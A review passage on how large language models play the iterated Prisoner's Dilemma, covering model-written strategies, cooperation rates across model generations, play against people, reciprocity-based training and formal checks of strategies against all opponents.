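A model can instead write out its strategy before play begins. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each, and had GPT-4o turn them into Python programs. They repeated this with three kinds of prompt:

- Default described the game directly.
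- Refine also asked the model to criticise and rewrite its strategy.
- Prose described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the model then adapted its plan to the game.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The requested attitude made a large difference to scores. Under the Default prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 points a round with each other but only 1.55 against its aggressive strategies. The aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 against the cooperative ones and 1.81 against each other. Neutral strategies played much like cooperative ones.

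Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, so a TFT player could trail by at most 0.005 points a round. The table shows how far each model's cooperative strategies trailed its own aggressive ones, in points per round.

| Model | Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.003 | 0.410 | 0.048 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.005 | 0.811 | 0.818 |
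| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.003 | 0.269 | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.084 |

Under the Default prompt, the four newer models stayed within TFT's limit on average. Under the other two prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies finished more than 800 points behind. Even the smallest gaps don't establish a guarantee, because each figure is an average over hundreds of pairings, in which one strategy's wins can cancel another's losses. The strategies also faced only the aggressive programs that the same model happened to write.

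Under the Default prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies finished slightly ahead of its cooperative ones head to head but earned less overall, averaging 1.06 points across all opponents compared with 2.32 for the cooperative strategies.

Both studies then let attitudes spread through populations of 12, in which players with higher total payoffs were more likely to be copied. If attitude made no difference, a population that started with four players of each kind would end up all aggressive 33 per cent of the time. Populations ended up all aggressive in 4 to 19 per cent of runs with the two older models and in 2 to 27 per cent with the four newer ones. When one move in ten went wrong, the range for the newer models rose to 14 to 40 per cent. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that newer models made outcomes worse in later work by Willis and colleagues, which used hundreds of agents and a different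 selection process.

The matches with errors come closest to testing recovery. Pairs of cooperative strategies written by GPT-4o averaged between 2.61 and 2.74 points, and those written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged between 2.05 and 2.51. At this error rate, two TFT players would average 2.25, and two players who always meant to cooperate would average 2.89. GPT-4o's strategies therefore repaired many mistakes, while Claude's did worse than TFT under two of the three prompts. But most of these pairs matched two different strategies, and efficiency depends on how copies of the same strategy do against each other when errors are rare.

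### Comparing models with each other and with people

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Across generations, the rate fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5 per cent (GPT-5 Nano), but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent (Gemini 2.0) to 56.8 per cent (Gemini 3). Results for one version are therefore a poor guide to the next, and newer models have been released since all these studies were done.

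The two extremes are not strictly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other frontier models played only fixed strategies, once per pairing, whereas GPT-5 Nano and the other cheaper models also played one another. A player who reciprocates will cooperate more or less often depending on whom it meets, so its responses are more informative:

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
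|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

If Claude Opus 4.6 forgave 4.5 per cent of the moves of a player that always defects (AllD), it would lose to that player by about 0.23 points a round with Axelrod's payoffs. Gemini 3 Flash would lose by only 0.015 points a round, but two copies of it would rarely return to cooperation after one defected by mistake. The forgiveness rates used here combine several games and all opponents, including AllD, so the actual losses to AllD could be higher or lower.

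The models had information that most matches lasted ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 per cent of cases up to round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 per cent of final rounds. Affonso considers only Claude's pattern robust to exploitation at the end of a match. This is true for the model's partner, but the model itself can be exploited, because a co-player who defects in the last round gains a 5-point advantage that the model can't win back.

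In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play GPT-5.2 or another person, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each round. Without communication, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 per cent of rounds. A single chat before the match raised this to 84 per cent, and a chat before every round raised it to 85 per cent. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round.

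GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine matches out of ten and rarely defected first. Of the strategies that Anwar and Georgalos considered, TFT described its play best, though GPT-5.2 punished defections for longer than people did. This is good evidence that a recent model plays something close to TFT against real co-players. It doesn't settle whether GPT-5.2 has either property, because the model never played a copy of itself and no moves went wrong. When players could chat, they cooperated so often that few rounds showed how a player responds to defection.

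In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models with published data on people. Over 100 rounds with a fixed partner, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round and earned the full 300 points. AllC, TFT and WSLS would have produced the same record, because they differ only after someone defects.

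### Training a model to cooperate and resist exploitation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, came closest to testing both properties. They concealed the name of the Prisoner's Dilemma and called the moves A and B. Several open models learned to defect when they were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, each rewarded for its own payoff. Agents trained this way could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B when it ran with little reasoning.

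Their alternative, called Advantage Alignment, changes how much credit a move receives during training. A move's advantage is how much better it turned out for a player than that player's average. Leaving out a discount factor, Alice's credit for a move is

her advantage + β × (the sum of her earlier advantages) × (Bob's advantage),

where β is a positive weight and recent rounds count more in the sum. If Bob has just exploited her, the sum is negative, so she gets more credit for moves that hurt him. If she has been doing well, she gets more credit for moves that help him. The effect resembles the Reciprocator's bonus for returning favours and retaliating.

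A version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained with this method cooperated with a copy of itself and defected against AllD. Piche and colleagues then froze the model and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to cooperate with the model instead of exploiting it.

However, that agent was trying to raise its own payoff, so it had no reason to give up points just to get ahead of the model. A stricter test of rivalry would reward the attacker for its lead over the model. Recovery from accidental defections would need a separate test.

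### Checking a written strategy against every opponent

Matches against chosen opponents can't rule out a loss to an untested one. A computer can check for such losses if the strategy is written as a program that looks only at the last m rounds, or whose memory has a fixed number of possible states. Such a program is a finite automaton, so the graph test for losing cycles and the test for recovery from slips both apply.

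For example, Willis and colleagues mention strategies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that try cooperating after several rounds of mutual defection. Suppose a program copies the co-player's last move, except that it also cooperates after three rounds of mutual defection in a row. It has only 64 histories to check, and the graph test would find this losing cycle:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
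| Program | C | D | D | D |
| Co-player | D | D | D | D |

The program falls behind by 5 points every four rounds, or 1.25 a round on average. The test shows the exact cycle, so the user could have the model change the rule and then rerun the test.

Programs that make random choices need a different method. The computer has to find the co-player's highest possible average lead, which is a standard planning problem when the number of states is finite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies often compare the two players' total payoffs, much as CURE compares their defections. These totals can grow without limit in an endless game, but they have a limited number of values in a match of 1,000 rounds, so the computer can work backwards from the last round to find the worst possible result. The programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) are harder to check because they can read the opponent's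 source code, so their moves may depend on more than the history of play.

*RevengeBench* (2026) has a language model attack a fixed program. The model revises its counter-strategy over five rounds of 30 simulations each, in some cases after seeing the program's code. These attacks can prove that the program has a weakness, but not that it has none.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked strategies written by language models against every possible opponent. Willis and colleagues point out that users can inspect and test a written strategy before using it, but they tested performance in tournaments and population simulations. They and Zúñiga Bolívar have published a total of 1,350 programs that researchers could check against every possible opponent.

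A similar check could cover a model that chooses its own moves, if its prompt shows only the last few rounds. *The Memory Curse* (2026) compares models that see 2 past rounds with models that see 80. Two rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma have only 16 possible histories, so a researcher could ask for the model's move many times after each one and test the resulting table.

A test result would apply only to the prompt used. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much cooperation changes with the format of the model's persona, the framing of the game and the layout of the history. A model that samples its moves also has some chance of making the wrong one, so it could at best come close to being a friendly rival. Running code that the model wrote in advance avoids both problems.
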